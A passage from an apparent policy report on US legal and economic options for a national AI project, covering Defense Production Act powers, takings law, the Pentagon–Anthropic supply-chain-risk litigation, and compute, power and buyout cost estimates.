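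A longer renewal might narrow Title I. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Presidents could easily meet this condition, since they declare national emergencies themselves. The bill's time limit could matter more to a national project, because the president could control the distribution of a material in the civilian market for only one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A state monopoly on new chips that relied on this power would therefore need a new law within about 18 months.

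By August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Some critics want tighter limits for all industries. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries.

### What the government could demand

The strength of the president's authority depends on what he or she demands of AI companies. Courts have tested almost none of these uses of that authority, so the ratings in the table are estimates.

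| Demand | Most suitable power | Strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call on new chips | Priority rating | Strong | Does not bind factories abroad |
| Computing time in existing data centres | Allocation | Moderate | Little used since the Korean War |
| An existing model on the usual terms | Priority rating | Strong | The company's limits on use still apply |
| An existing model without those limits | Allocation | Disputed | The company can call it a different product |
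| A retrained model | Compelled contract | Weak | New product, and possibly protected speech |
| A copy of the weights | Compelled contract or allocation | Disputed | Many developers never sell their weights |
| A halt to commercial service | Allocation | Weak | The Act is about supply, not bans |
| Ownership of the company | None | None | Title II expired in 1953 |

The government has a strong claim to new chips because it would be asking only for earlier delivery of an ordinary product. A rated order would require Nvidia to supply the project before its other customers. But TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips in Taiwan, where the Act does not apply, so the government could not order TSMC's factories there to produce more.

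The law is less clear when the government wants access to an existing model but rejects the company's terms. Officials could argue that a model without usage limits is the same product because its weights are identical. The company could reply that the limits are part of what it sells. Federal rules let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks neither side is certain to win, but that the law's broad wording on allocation may favour the government.

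A demand to retrain a model looks much more like a demand for a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, accepts that some agencies think they can compel companies to make things they do not normally supply, but argues that Congress would have clearly stated this power if it had meant to grant it. Federal rules also generally let companies refuse orders for items they do not supply. The government could answer that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology.

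The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request. The FBI relied on a much vaguer law than the Defense Production Act, so the government would have a stronger case against an AI company. But judges might still hesitate to make a company build something it objected to.

Handing over weights would require no new work, which helps the government's case. A developer that sells access only over the internet could still argue that a copy of its weights is an item it does not supply. That defence would be weaker for a company that already publishes its weights or installs copies on customers' machines.

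Ordering a company to halt commercial service would stretch the Act furthest. The government might take so many chips that the company could no longer serve the public, but it would have to show that it needed the chips for defence. If officials wanted to keep a dangerous model away from the public, a law about production would be a poor basis for the order, because the problem would not be a shortage. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, expects a company facing an order to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend it, which a court can do within days.

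### Seizure by presidential order

In April 1952, President Truman tried to take over the steel industry without relying on a statute. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, so he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies kept ownership, and their managers ran the mills on the government's behalf. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution.

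Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. He put the steel seizure in the weakest group because Congress had set other procedures for such disputes and had rejected a seizure power in 1947. Truman had also not used the requisition power then in the Defense Production Act, which the government's lawyers called too slow and cumbersome.

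A president who seized OpenAI by decree would be in a similar position, and would lack even the requisition power that Truman did not use. The government might cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran although no statute expressly allowed it. The justices inferred Congress's consent from its long acceptance of similar settlements. Presidents have no comparable practice of seizing technology companies in peacetime.

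Two older laws still allow the government to occupy plants. One applies in wartime or when war is imminent, and covers companies that refuse to supply the armed forces. The other, from 1948, covers companies that refuse orders for goods Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear programme. Congress wrote both for factories, so the government would have to persuade judges that a data centre is a plant and that a model is something a plant produces. Both provide for temporary possession, so they would suit a short emergency better than a programme lasting many years.

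### Paying the owners

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. This usually means market value, which could be trillions of dollars for the leading AI companies. The government can often take the property first and argue about the price later, so the requirement affects the cost of a takeover more than its speed. Congress cannot remove the obligation by passing a law, so the unpaid confiscation that Ackerman wants would require a constitutional amendment or a change in the Supreme Court's interpretation.

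Temporary control can be expensive too. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha and stopped it from serving its regular customers. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that compensation had to cover the value of those customers as well as the building and machines. An AI company could make the same claim if its users moved to a competitor while the state was running it.

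The government does not have to pay for every loss it causes. In 1942 it ordered gold mines to close so that workers and equipment could go to more useful mines. The Supreme Court decided in 1958 that this was regulation, not a taking, because the government had never occupied or used the gold mines. A temporary order to stop commercial AI services might therefore cost the government much less than using the companies' chips itself, if a law authorised the order.

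It is especially uncertain whether AI companies that rent their chips would be compensated. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a firm had a contract to buy steel cheaply, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output. The Supreme Court denied the firm compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. Yet in 1931 the court awarded compensation to a paper company that lost its right to draw water when the government took the output of a power plant at Niagara Falls. If the government took over Microsoft's or Amazon's data centres, OpenAI's or Anthropic's compensation could depend on whether its contract gave it rights over particular machines or only promised it a service.

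If the government copied a company's model weights, the company would still have its own copy. It could nevertheless claim compensation for losing exclusive control, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. However, a court would find it hard to value a copy that the government kept secret and did not sell.

### Free speech and unclear statutes

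Companies could also argue that training a model is a form of speech. If a developer makes editorial choices when it trains a model to refuse some requests, an order to remove those refusals might force the developer to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some decisions by social media companies about what to show users as protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends to algorithms. Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled for AI. The argument is weak against an order for chips or computing time, because such an order doesn't change what a model produces.

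The "major questions doctrine" is a broader obstacle. Under it, judges expect Congress to speak clearly before they accept that an agency or a president has a power of great economic or political importance. According to Rozenshtein, the Supreme Court used the doctrine to strike down most of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs shortly before the Anthropic dispute. The government could reply that the Defense Production Act plainly lets presidents direct parts of the economy. That argument is good if officials only want their orders filled first, but weak if they rely on the word "facilities" to merge several of the country's most valuable companies.

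### Keeping private research secret

The government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. It could classify what a company produced under a defence contract, but it could not simply declare the company's existing weights secret. Officials who want secrecy therefore have a reason to sign contracts before the most important research is done.

The main exception is the Atomic Energy Act, which places automatic restrictions on nuclear information. These restrictions don't cover a general AI model. But if a model produced a new bomb design, the Act would probably restrict the design at once, and officials might argue that the Act also covered model weights that could reproduce the design. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar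 information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the restriction was compatible with free speech.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security. Each order lasts a year and can be renewed, and the inventor can claim compensation. These orders would be of little use against AI developers, because a company can keep its training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for a patent. Export controls partly address this, since the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company shares controlled technology with foreigners, including foreign employees in the United States, but they do not stop American employees from sharing it with one another.

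### What would need a new law

A president could begin a national project with contracts, priority ratings and a voluntary agreement between the companies. To complete one against their wishes, the government would need Congress to pass a law that let it:

- take ownership of AI companies or force them to merge;
- ban private training runs above a certain size;
- stop companies from selling models that officials had not approved;
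- make private AI research secret from the moment someone produces it.

Such a law would overcome the objection in *Youngstown* and most arguments based on the major questions doctrine. The government would still have to pay for what it took and respect free speech.

Congress could also give the government control of AI companies without ownership, as it did with the railways in the First World War. President Wilson took them over in December 1917 under a law that allowed the government to seize transport in wartime. The following March, Congress promised the owners an annual payment based on their average operating income over three earlier years. The government returned the railways in 1920. A payment based on past income would work badly for AI companies with large losses and fast-growing sales, because it would be far below what investors expect to earn.

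### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The closest test of these powers is the dispute over the limits that Anthropic set on military use of its Claude models. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write an "any lawful use" term into the Pentagon's AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act if the company did not accept such a term by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

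The government tried to exclude Anthropic rather than force it to sell. Trump and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, noted that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by calling Anthropic a risk to its supply chain while threatening to use a law meant for goods that defence cannot do without.

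The Pentagon relied on two separate procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the resulting designations in different courts. It challenged the first designation and the wider ban in a federal district court in California. The second designation came under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the legal blog Notice & Comment describes as rarely used. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that this law sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

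In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic on 26 March, and the government appealed. During the case, government lawyers described the ban as much narrower than the original announcement had. They told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley.

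The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. In a passage MeriTalk quoted, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of courts managing how the military obtained AI during a conflict. However, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported that the judges agreed the case needed a quick decision.

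In late August, Lin issued a full ruling against the government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the evidence the government submitted to justify its actions "slim". Lin found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

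On 25 September the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the second designation, ruling two to one against Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use in its systems was a national security risk of the kind the 2018 law covers. Judge Karen Henderson dissented (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon does not have to use Claude because of the California ruling, and the D.C. ruling does not revive the ban on all business with contractors.

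Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary almost unchecked power over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and that Congress's own words pointed to different threats. On 20 November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by then.

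The judges in these cases considered when the Pentagon may stop buying from a company. They did not decide whether the government can compel an AI company to do anything, and a takeover would require the power to make the company work for the state or give up its property. No court has ruled on the threat to use the Defense Production Act, because the government never issued the order.

The dispute does show how officials can pressure a company without taking it over. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a developer that rejects the Pentagon's terms may lose its military sales and its place in other contractors' military work. The CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. This pressure might persuade some companies to join a "voluntary"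 project. By late February, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had done so for classified work. But Anthropic gave up the business instead, so the pressure would not have secured its researchers or model weights for a government that needed them.

### The Chinese state's powers

China's written law resembles American law in some ways. Its constitution provides for compensation when the state takes private property, and its 2010 defence mobilisation law sets out how officials may requisition civilian property and pay for it. Other laws go further, such as the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work.

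The larger difference is that Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so no judge could stop the leadership from taking over an industry the way the Supreme Court stopped Truman. The party also has committees inside private companies, and officials can withhold licences or investigate executives, which makes formal seizure less necessary. A Chinese developer in Anthropic's position would have had little chance of suing the defence ministry and winning in one court while it appealed in another.

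## Assembling the chips, electricity and money

By the end of 2026 the United States probably had enough AI chips for the training run that Berg and Ho projected for the end of 2027. But companies owned those chips, had spread them across dozens of sites and were using them for customers, advertising and experiments. A government would gain more compute by gathering these chips than by adding an Apollo-sized budget to what companies already spend. Even so, merging the five leading labs would make a training run of any given size possible only about nine months sooner.

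### Berg and Ho's estimate, step by step

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 how much compute a project could gather, using two methods. One starts from a budget:

1. The government spends at the Apollo level, $244 billion a year, for three years.
2. Hardware takes 80 per cent of the money, or about $195 billion a year.
3. In the first year, a dollar buys 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second, which works out at about $45,000 for each H100. Speed per dollar improves by 30 per cent a year, so three years of purchases provide 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times as much speed as the first year's. That makes 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second.
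4. This speed is for numbers stored in 16 binary digits. Developers can train with less precise 8-bit numbers, which doubles it to 3.4 × 10^22.
5. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a real run reaches about 40 per cent of the peak, or 1.4 × 10^22.
6. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

In one line, the sum is:

0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10^10) × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

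If the project spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project, $122 billion a year, the estimated training run would halve to about 6 × 10^28 FLOP. Either run would be far larger than the largest at the time, Grok 3's, which took about 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

The other method starts from the chips that Americans would own anyway. Berg and Ho valued the AI hardware already in the country at $99 billion after depreciation, and projected that buyers would add about $230 billion worth a year. A project that took nearly all of it would have about 27 million H100-equivalents. They estimated that these could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. That seems slightly high. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so 27 million of them running at 40 per cent of peak would perform about 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP in that time. This is still close to their headline figure of 2 × 10^29.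 Training in 16-bit numbers would halve all these results.

### The electricity figure

Berg and Ho calculated that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City's average use of 5.7 GW. The true need is probably about 2.5 times their estimate.

They started from a server with eight H100s, which draws 10,200 watts, and added 10 per cent for cooling and other overheads. That comes to about 1,400 watts per chip, or 38 GW for 27 million chips. They also assumed that new chips become 40 per cent more energy-efficient every year. To bring 38 GW down to 7.4 GW, the average chip would have to be five times as efficient as an H100. That would take almost five years at that pace, but the project would buy its chips over about three years.

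The numbers fit if Berg and Ho also multiplied the power draw by the 40 per cent utilisation rate they list among their assumptions. But utilisation measures how much of a chip's peak arithmetic speed a run achieves, and a chip waiting for data still draws much of its full power. Without that multiplication, the project needs 7.4 ÷ 0.4 = 18.5 GW.

Data from working systems also support the higher figure:

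| Source of the figure | Power | H100-equivalents | Watts for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho's estimate | 7.4 GW | 27 million | 270 |
| The same estimate, corrected | 18.5 GW | 27 million | 690 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | 1,090 |
| Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, 2026 | 1.1 GW | 0.7 million | 1,570 |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a similar result for the whole world. More than 15 million H100-equivalents would draw over 10 GW before overheads. Overheads roughly double that, so each H100-equivalent needs around 1,300 watts. Even 18.5 GW would therefore be enough only if the chips were much more efficient than those in use at the end of 2025. That efficiency is plausible for chips bought in 2026 and 2027, but the efficiency needed for 7.4 GW is not.

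The correction weakens Berg and Ho's conclusion that power would not hold the project back. They noted that companies planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired generation in 2027, which would cover 7.4 GW but less than half of 18.5 GW. They also suggested expanding the power supply at one of two large sites already under construction. Beyond the power already planned for each site, reaching 7.4 GW would take about 2 per cent of Texas's generating capacity at Abilene or 6 per cent of Pennsylvania's at Homer City. Reaching 18.5 GW would take about 10 or 29 per cent. Berg and Ho counted on requisitioning nearby power plants, which the Defense Production Act no longer allows.

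Time is a bigger obstacle here than money. Berg and Ho priced the new generating plant at about $8 billion, so 18.5 GW might cost $20 billion, a small sum next to the cost of the chips. But earlier research by Epoch AI found that power plants larger than 3 GW have usually taken around five years to build, whereas xAI built its first Colossus data centre in just over four months. Berg and Ho expected government backing to shorten the wait for power considerably.

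They also deliberately chose the hardest case, a single run in one place. Existing chips are already connected to the grid, so if the project left them where they were, the shortage would affect only new sites.

### The same sum with 2026 figures

The number of chips has grown faster than Berg and Ho expected. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 per cent of all AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Multiplying the three figures gives about 30 million H100-equivalents in the country at the end of 2026. Different assumptions about growth and installation time give a range of 22 million to 35 million.

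At 40 per cent of peak speed, 30 million H100-equivalents could perform 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. This would match Berg and Ho's headline figure a year early, but only if every AI chip in the country were used for nothing else.

Five companies own most of the chips the project would need. The table shows their worldwide holdings at the end of 2025. Google's figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and the others are Epoch AI estimates in an article reposted on longform.social.

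| Owner | H100-equivalents | Main types of chip |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | Mostly its own TPUs |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | Nvidia |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | Nvidia and its own Trainium |
| Meta | about 2.25 million | Nvidia and AMD |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | Nvidia |

Ownership is more complicated than the table shows. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors own part of some data centres through joint ventures, and that companies use other data centres as collateral for loans. A government that took these chips would have to deal with investors and lenders as well as the companies.

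No single site comes close to holding 30 million H100-equivalents. The largest data centre in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, was due to reach about 1.1 million in July 2026. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, one site would reach 27 million in early 2029. The largest site planned for 2027, in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would hold 3.5 million in November 2027 and could perform about 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. A run as large as the one Berg and Ho described would need at least eight sites of that size, or one far bigger than any that companies have planned.

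### What public money would add

Companies already spend a larger share of American GDP on AI than the government spent on Apollo. Bank of America analysts expected five technology companies to spend $399 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to Fortune (2025), or about 1.3 per cent of GDP. For 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put capital spending by the big cloud companies at nearly $700 billion. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) estimated that roughly 75 per cent of such spending is for AI. Some also goes to data centres abroad. The table adjusts for both, taking GDP as $32 trillion and assuming that 72 per cent of the AI spending is in the United States.

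| Spending in a year | Amount in the 2026 economy | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak share | $128 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA's peak share during Apollo | $256 billion | 0.8% |
| Big cloud companies' capital spending | $700 billion | 2.2% |
| The part for AI | $525 billion | 1.6% |
| The part for AI in the United States | $378 billion | 1.2% |

Using a broader count, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports total AI capital spending approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or 3 per cent of American GDP. Even the lowest private figure in the table is about one and a half times NASA's share.

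An extra $256 billion from the government, equal to a year of Apollo-level spending, would not give a national project a commanding lead in compute. According to Epoch AI, the New Carlisle data centre in Indiana cost $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. At that price, $256 billion would buy about 5.1 million H100-equivalents, which would require 8 GW. OpenAI was on course to roughly quadruple its compute in 2026, to around 7 million H100-equivalents. A project that only bought new chips might therefore end its first year with less compute than the largest company. Newer chips are better value than those at New Carlisle, but that would help the companies as well as the project.

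The chip industry also probably could not fill such a large extra order quickly. Demand was so strong in 2026 that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent, and Axios reported that the supply of compute fell short of demand despite record spending. If factories cannot raise output, a government buyer will mostly push up prices or use its legal right to priority to take chips that companies had ordered. The government would have more chips, but the country's total would stay about the same.

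Public money would matter more if private money ran out. The five largest cloud companies' capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and they have increasingly borrowed to cover the gap. Epoch AI calculates that once the top labs are using most of the world's compute, continuing to quadruple their own every year would require total spending to more than double annually. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to exceed $2 trillion in 2028. Companies could not keep this up unless AI greatly accelerated economic growth, but a government could do so for a year or two if it was willing to borrow on a wartime scale.

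At New Carlisle's prices, the trillion-dollar cluster that Aschenbrenner forecast would have 20 million H100-equivalents and need about 31 GW. The forecast seems less strange given that companies were close to spending a trillion dollars a year without money from Congress, although that spending was divided among many clusters and owners.

### What merging alone buys

If a government adds no new chips and simply merges the existing projects, a short formula gives the time it gains. Suppose that merging makes the largest project's compute *k* times as big, and that the largest training runs grow *g*-fold every year. Without a merger, the leading company would reach the merged project's size after *t* years, when *g*^*t* = *k*. So:

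*t* = ln(*k*) / ln(*g*)

Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation would give the largest project 4 to 5 times as much compute. At the growth rate they used, 4-fold a year, that is equivalent to between 1 year and ln(5)/ln(4) = 1.16 years of growth. This assumes that the project would devote the same fraction of its compute to its largest run as a company does.

Both inputs have changed. At the end of 2025 the five leading labs together used 6.1 million H100-equivalents and OpenAI used 1.74 million, so merging the five gives a *k* of 3.5. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute grows about 5-fold a year, with a likely range of 4 to 6. The gain falls to ln(3.5)/ln(5) = 0.78 years, or about nine months. The table shows how the gain depends on what the government merges.

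| What the project combines | *k* | Months gained if *g* = 4 | If *g* = 5 | If *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five labs | 3.5 | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| Only the three that mainly use Nvidia chips | 1.9 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| The five labs, with no more service to customers | 7.0 | 17 | 15 | 13 |
| All AI chips in the United States | 6.6 | 16 | 14 | 13 |

The three labs in the second row are OpenAI, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The third row uses Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research, and assumes the other labs did the same. Cutting off customers doubles the compute available for research and training, which equals only about five more months of growth at the 5-fold annual rate.

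Merging five labs would give the largest at most five times its current compute, because it must already hold at least a fifth of the total. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is at most one year's growth.

The growth rate is the weaker of the two inputs, because companies have disclosed little about their training runs since early 2025. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of is still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have done 24 times as much computation in 100 days. Companies therefore already have the compute for much larger runs but choose to use it for other things. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that most research compute goes to experiments before the final run. A national project could shift some of that compute into one enormous run, but its researchers would have fewer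 experiments to learn from.

A merger brings the schedule forward once but does not make compute grow faster afterwards. If bad management slowed the merged project's compute growth from 5-fold to 4-fold a year, the advantage of merging five labs would disappear after about five and a half years. At 3-fold growth, it would disappear after about two and a half years.

Merging is worth more when new chips are scarce. If war or a blockade cut growth to 1.5-fold a year, a company would need about three years to grow as much as the project had gained by merging. The same would apply if growth slowed because the industry ran out of money. A government that expected either might have a good reason to centralise, even though the gain is small under normal conditions.

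Whether nine months matters also depends on how much compute China has. About 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up there, which suggests that all Chinese developers together had around 1.6 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone had slightly more. If China merged all its compute, it could roughly match the largest American company. The US government could therefore stay level without merging American companies, but it would need to merge them to keep a several-fold lead over a centralised China. Smuggled chips could narrow that lead.

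Some of the merging may also happen through the market. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In an Epoch AI illustration, two companies that together start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples, have about 80 per cent within five years. Companies can also pool chips by renting them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of SpaceXAI's first Colossus data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second.

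### Why chips are hard to combine

The calculations so far treat all chips as available and interchangeable. In practice, companies were already using most of them to earn money. Google uses its chips to run Gemini, rank search results and advertisements, and serve cloud customers, who take up about half of its capacity. Meta also uses its chips to choose what people see on Instagram. A project could start with the chips doing the least valuable work, but companies were short of compute in 2026, so few chips were idle.

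The hardware also differs. Engineers adapt a model's code to a particular chip's memory and the links between chips, so a program that runs well on Nvidia hardware may need months of work before it runs well on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Counting in H100-equivalents hides these differences because it compares only peak arithmetic speed. *Data Insights* shows how much this can matter, reporting that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Anthropic already uses all three kinds of chip, so a project could too, but it would probably give each kind separate work instead of joining them all in one run.

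Distance creates a similar problem. During pre-training, each group of chips processes a different portion of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The groups must combine their changes before they continue. This takes very little time inside one building, but between sites hundreds of miles apart the changes must travel over long-distance fibre, and thousands of chips may stand idle. Engineers can reduce the delay by compressing the changes or exchanging them less often, but the model may then learn less from each step.

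Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of six American data centres with three different owners, and Anthropic is only one of the five labs. A project would need faster links between many such sites, or would have to wait for larger ones. Much of post-training is better suited to scattered sites, because it consists of letting copies of a model attempt problems and then scoring the results. The copies can run anywhere and send back only their answers. As post-training grows in importance, a project loses less by having its chips scattered instead of in one giant site.

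Moving the chips to one place would solve the distance problem but bring back the electricity problem. The project would have to find power, cooling and buildings for hardware that already had all three, and the chips would be idle in the meantime. Even a three-month move would be a heavy loss against a gain of nine months.

The project would also depend on new chips from Taiwan. When capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, more than 60 per cent of the chips in use at the end of that year are new. A project that lost its Taiwanese supply for a year would therefore finish with less than 40 per cent of the compute it had planned. Berg and Ho acknowledged this weakness in their estimate, since a crisis over Taiwan might itself persuade a government to start a project.

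Even with the chips in place, a project could not safely start with its largest run. Developers first train smaller models to learn how the design behaves as it grows, and to find faults that would ruin a run costing billions. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than its developers expected, and Berg and Ho suggest that this preparation may be part of the reason. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 500 times as large as the largest run of early 2025. If researchers went up tenfold at a time and each run lasted 100 days, the three runs would take about ten months, not counting time to study the results in between. The need for these intermediate runs is a serious objection to a crash programme, but a much weaker one to a plain merger, which would bring a 3.5-fold increase, less than the industry usually manages in a year.

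### The price of a buyout

Of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic would be the easiest for a government to buy whole. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI belong to larger companies, so the government would have to split them off or also buy businesses it had no use for.

A private company's valuation dates from its last sale of shares and can quickly become too low or too high. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's at more than $40 billion in August. Together the two companies were selling about $85 billion a year. The table shows what they would cost at different multiples of that revenue.

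| Price as a multiple of revenue | Cost of both companies | Share of US GDP | Equivalent years of Apollo-level spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.85 trillion | 2.7% | 3.3 |
| 20 | $1.7 trillion | 5.3% | 6.6 |
| 30 | $2.55 trillion | 8.0% | 10.0 |

The multiples are only illustrative, because the compensation would depend on the market price at the time. Investors pay more for companies that are growing this fast, but their enthusiasm can fade. Axios cited a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because of its heavy spending on compute, while Anthropic had benefited from showing more restraint.

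That price would include hardly any chips. New chips and data centres equal to everything the five labs used at the end of 2025 would cost about $306 billion at New Carlisle's prices, less than a fifth of the middle price in the table. The companies are expensive mostly because investors expect large future profits, which a government interested in military power has little reason to buy.

Renting would be cheaper still at the start. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute and had an average of roughly 1 million H100-equivalents, which works out to about $16,000 each for the year. At that rate, renting the compute of all five labs would cost about $100 billion a year. After the 2026 price rise it would cost about $130 billion, which is almost exactly the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. But the government would have to outbid current users, which would push the price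 up again, and a long rental would eventually cost more than building.

A takeover would also be expensive. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter. The two companies' sales nearly covered that combined $90 billion. If a project stopped selling to the public, it would lose this revenue, and taxpayers would have to cover the existing spending, about 0.3 per cent of GDP a year, before the project bought anything new.

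A shorter interruption, in which the two companies stopped serving customers for a single 100-day run, would cost them less, about $23 billion in sales. But businesses that had built their work around these models would look for alternatives, and OpenAI's products alone had around a billion users. Many customers could switch to models whose weights anyone can download, which trailed the best closed models by only about four months in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Some of the best known of these come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, so a project meant to keep America ahead could push American companies' customers towards Chinese models.

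## Recruiting researchers and keeping the work secret

The US government can force a company to deliver chips, but it cannot legally force a civilian researcher to work without a military draft. Researchers who disliked a national project could join another firm, move abroad, or retire after a few years on an AI salary. A project would also restrict its staff far more than their current employers do, because protecting models and methods from foreign spies requires controlling the people who know about them.

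### How many people, and where they come from

Nobody publishes a count of frontier researchers. Aschenbrenner's figure of a few hundred is plausible for the core researchers who design the models, but they depend on many engineers. Anthropic had roughly 5,000 staff in June 2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026), though this probably includes sales and administration. A project that merged several labs would probably have to vet several thousand people.

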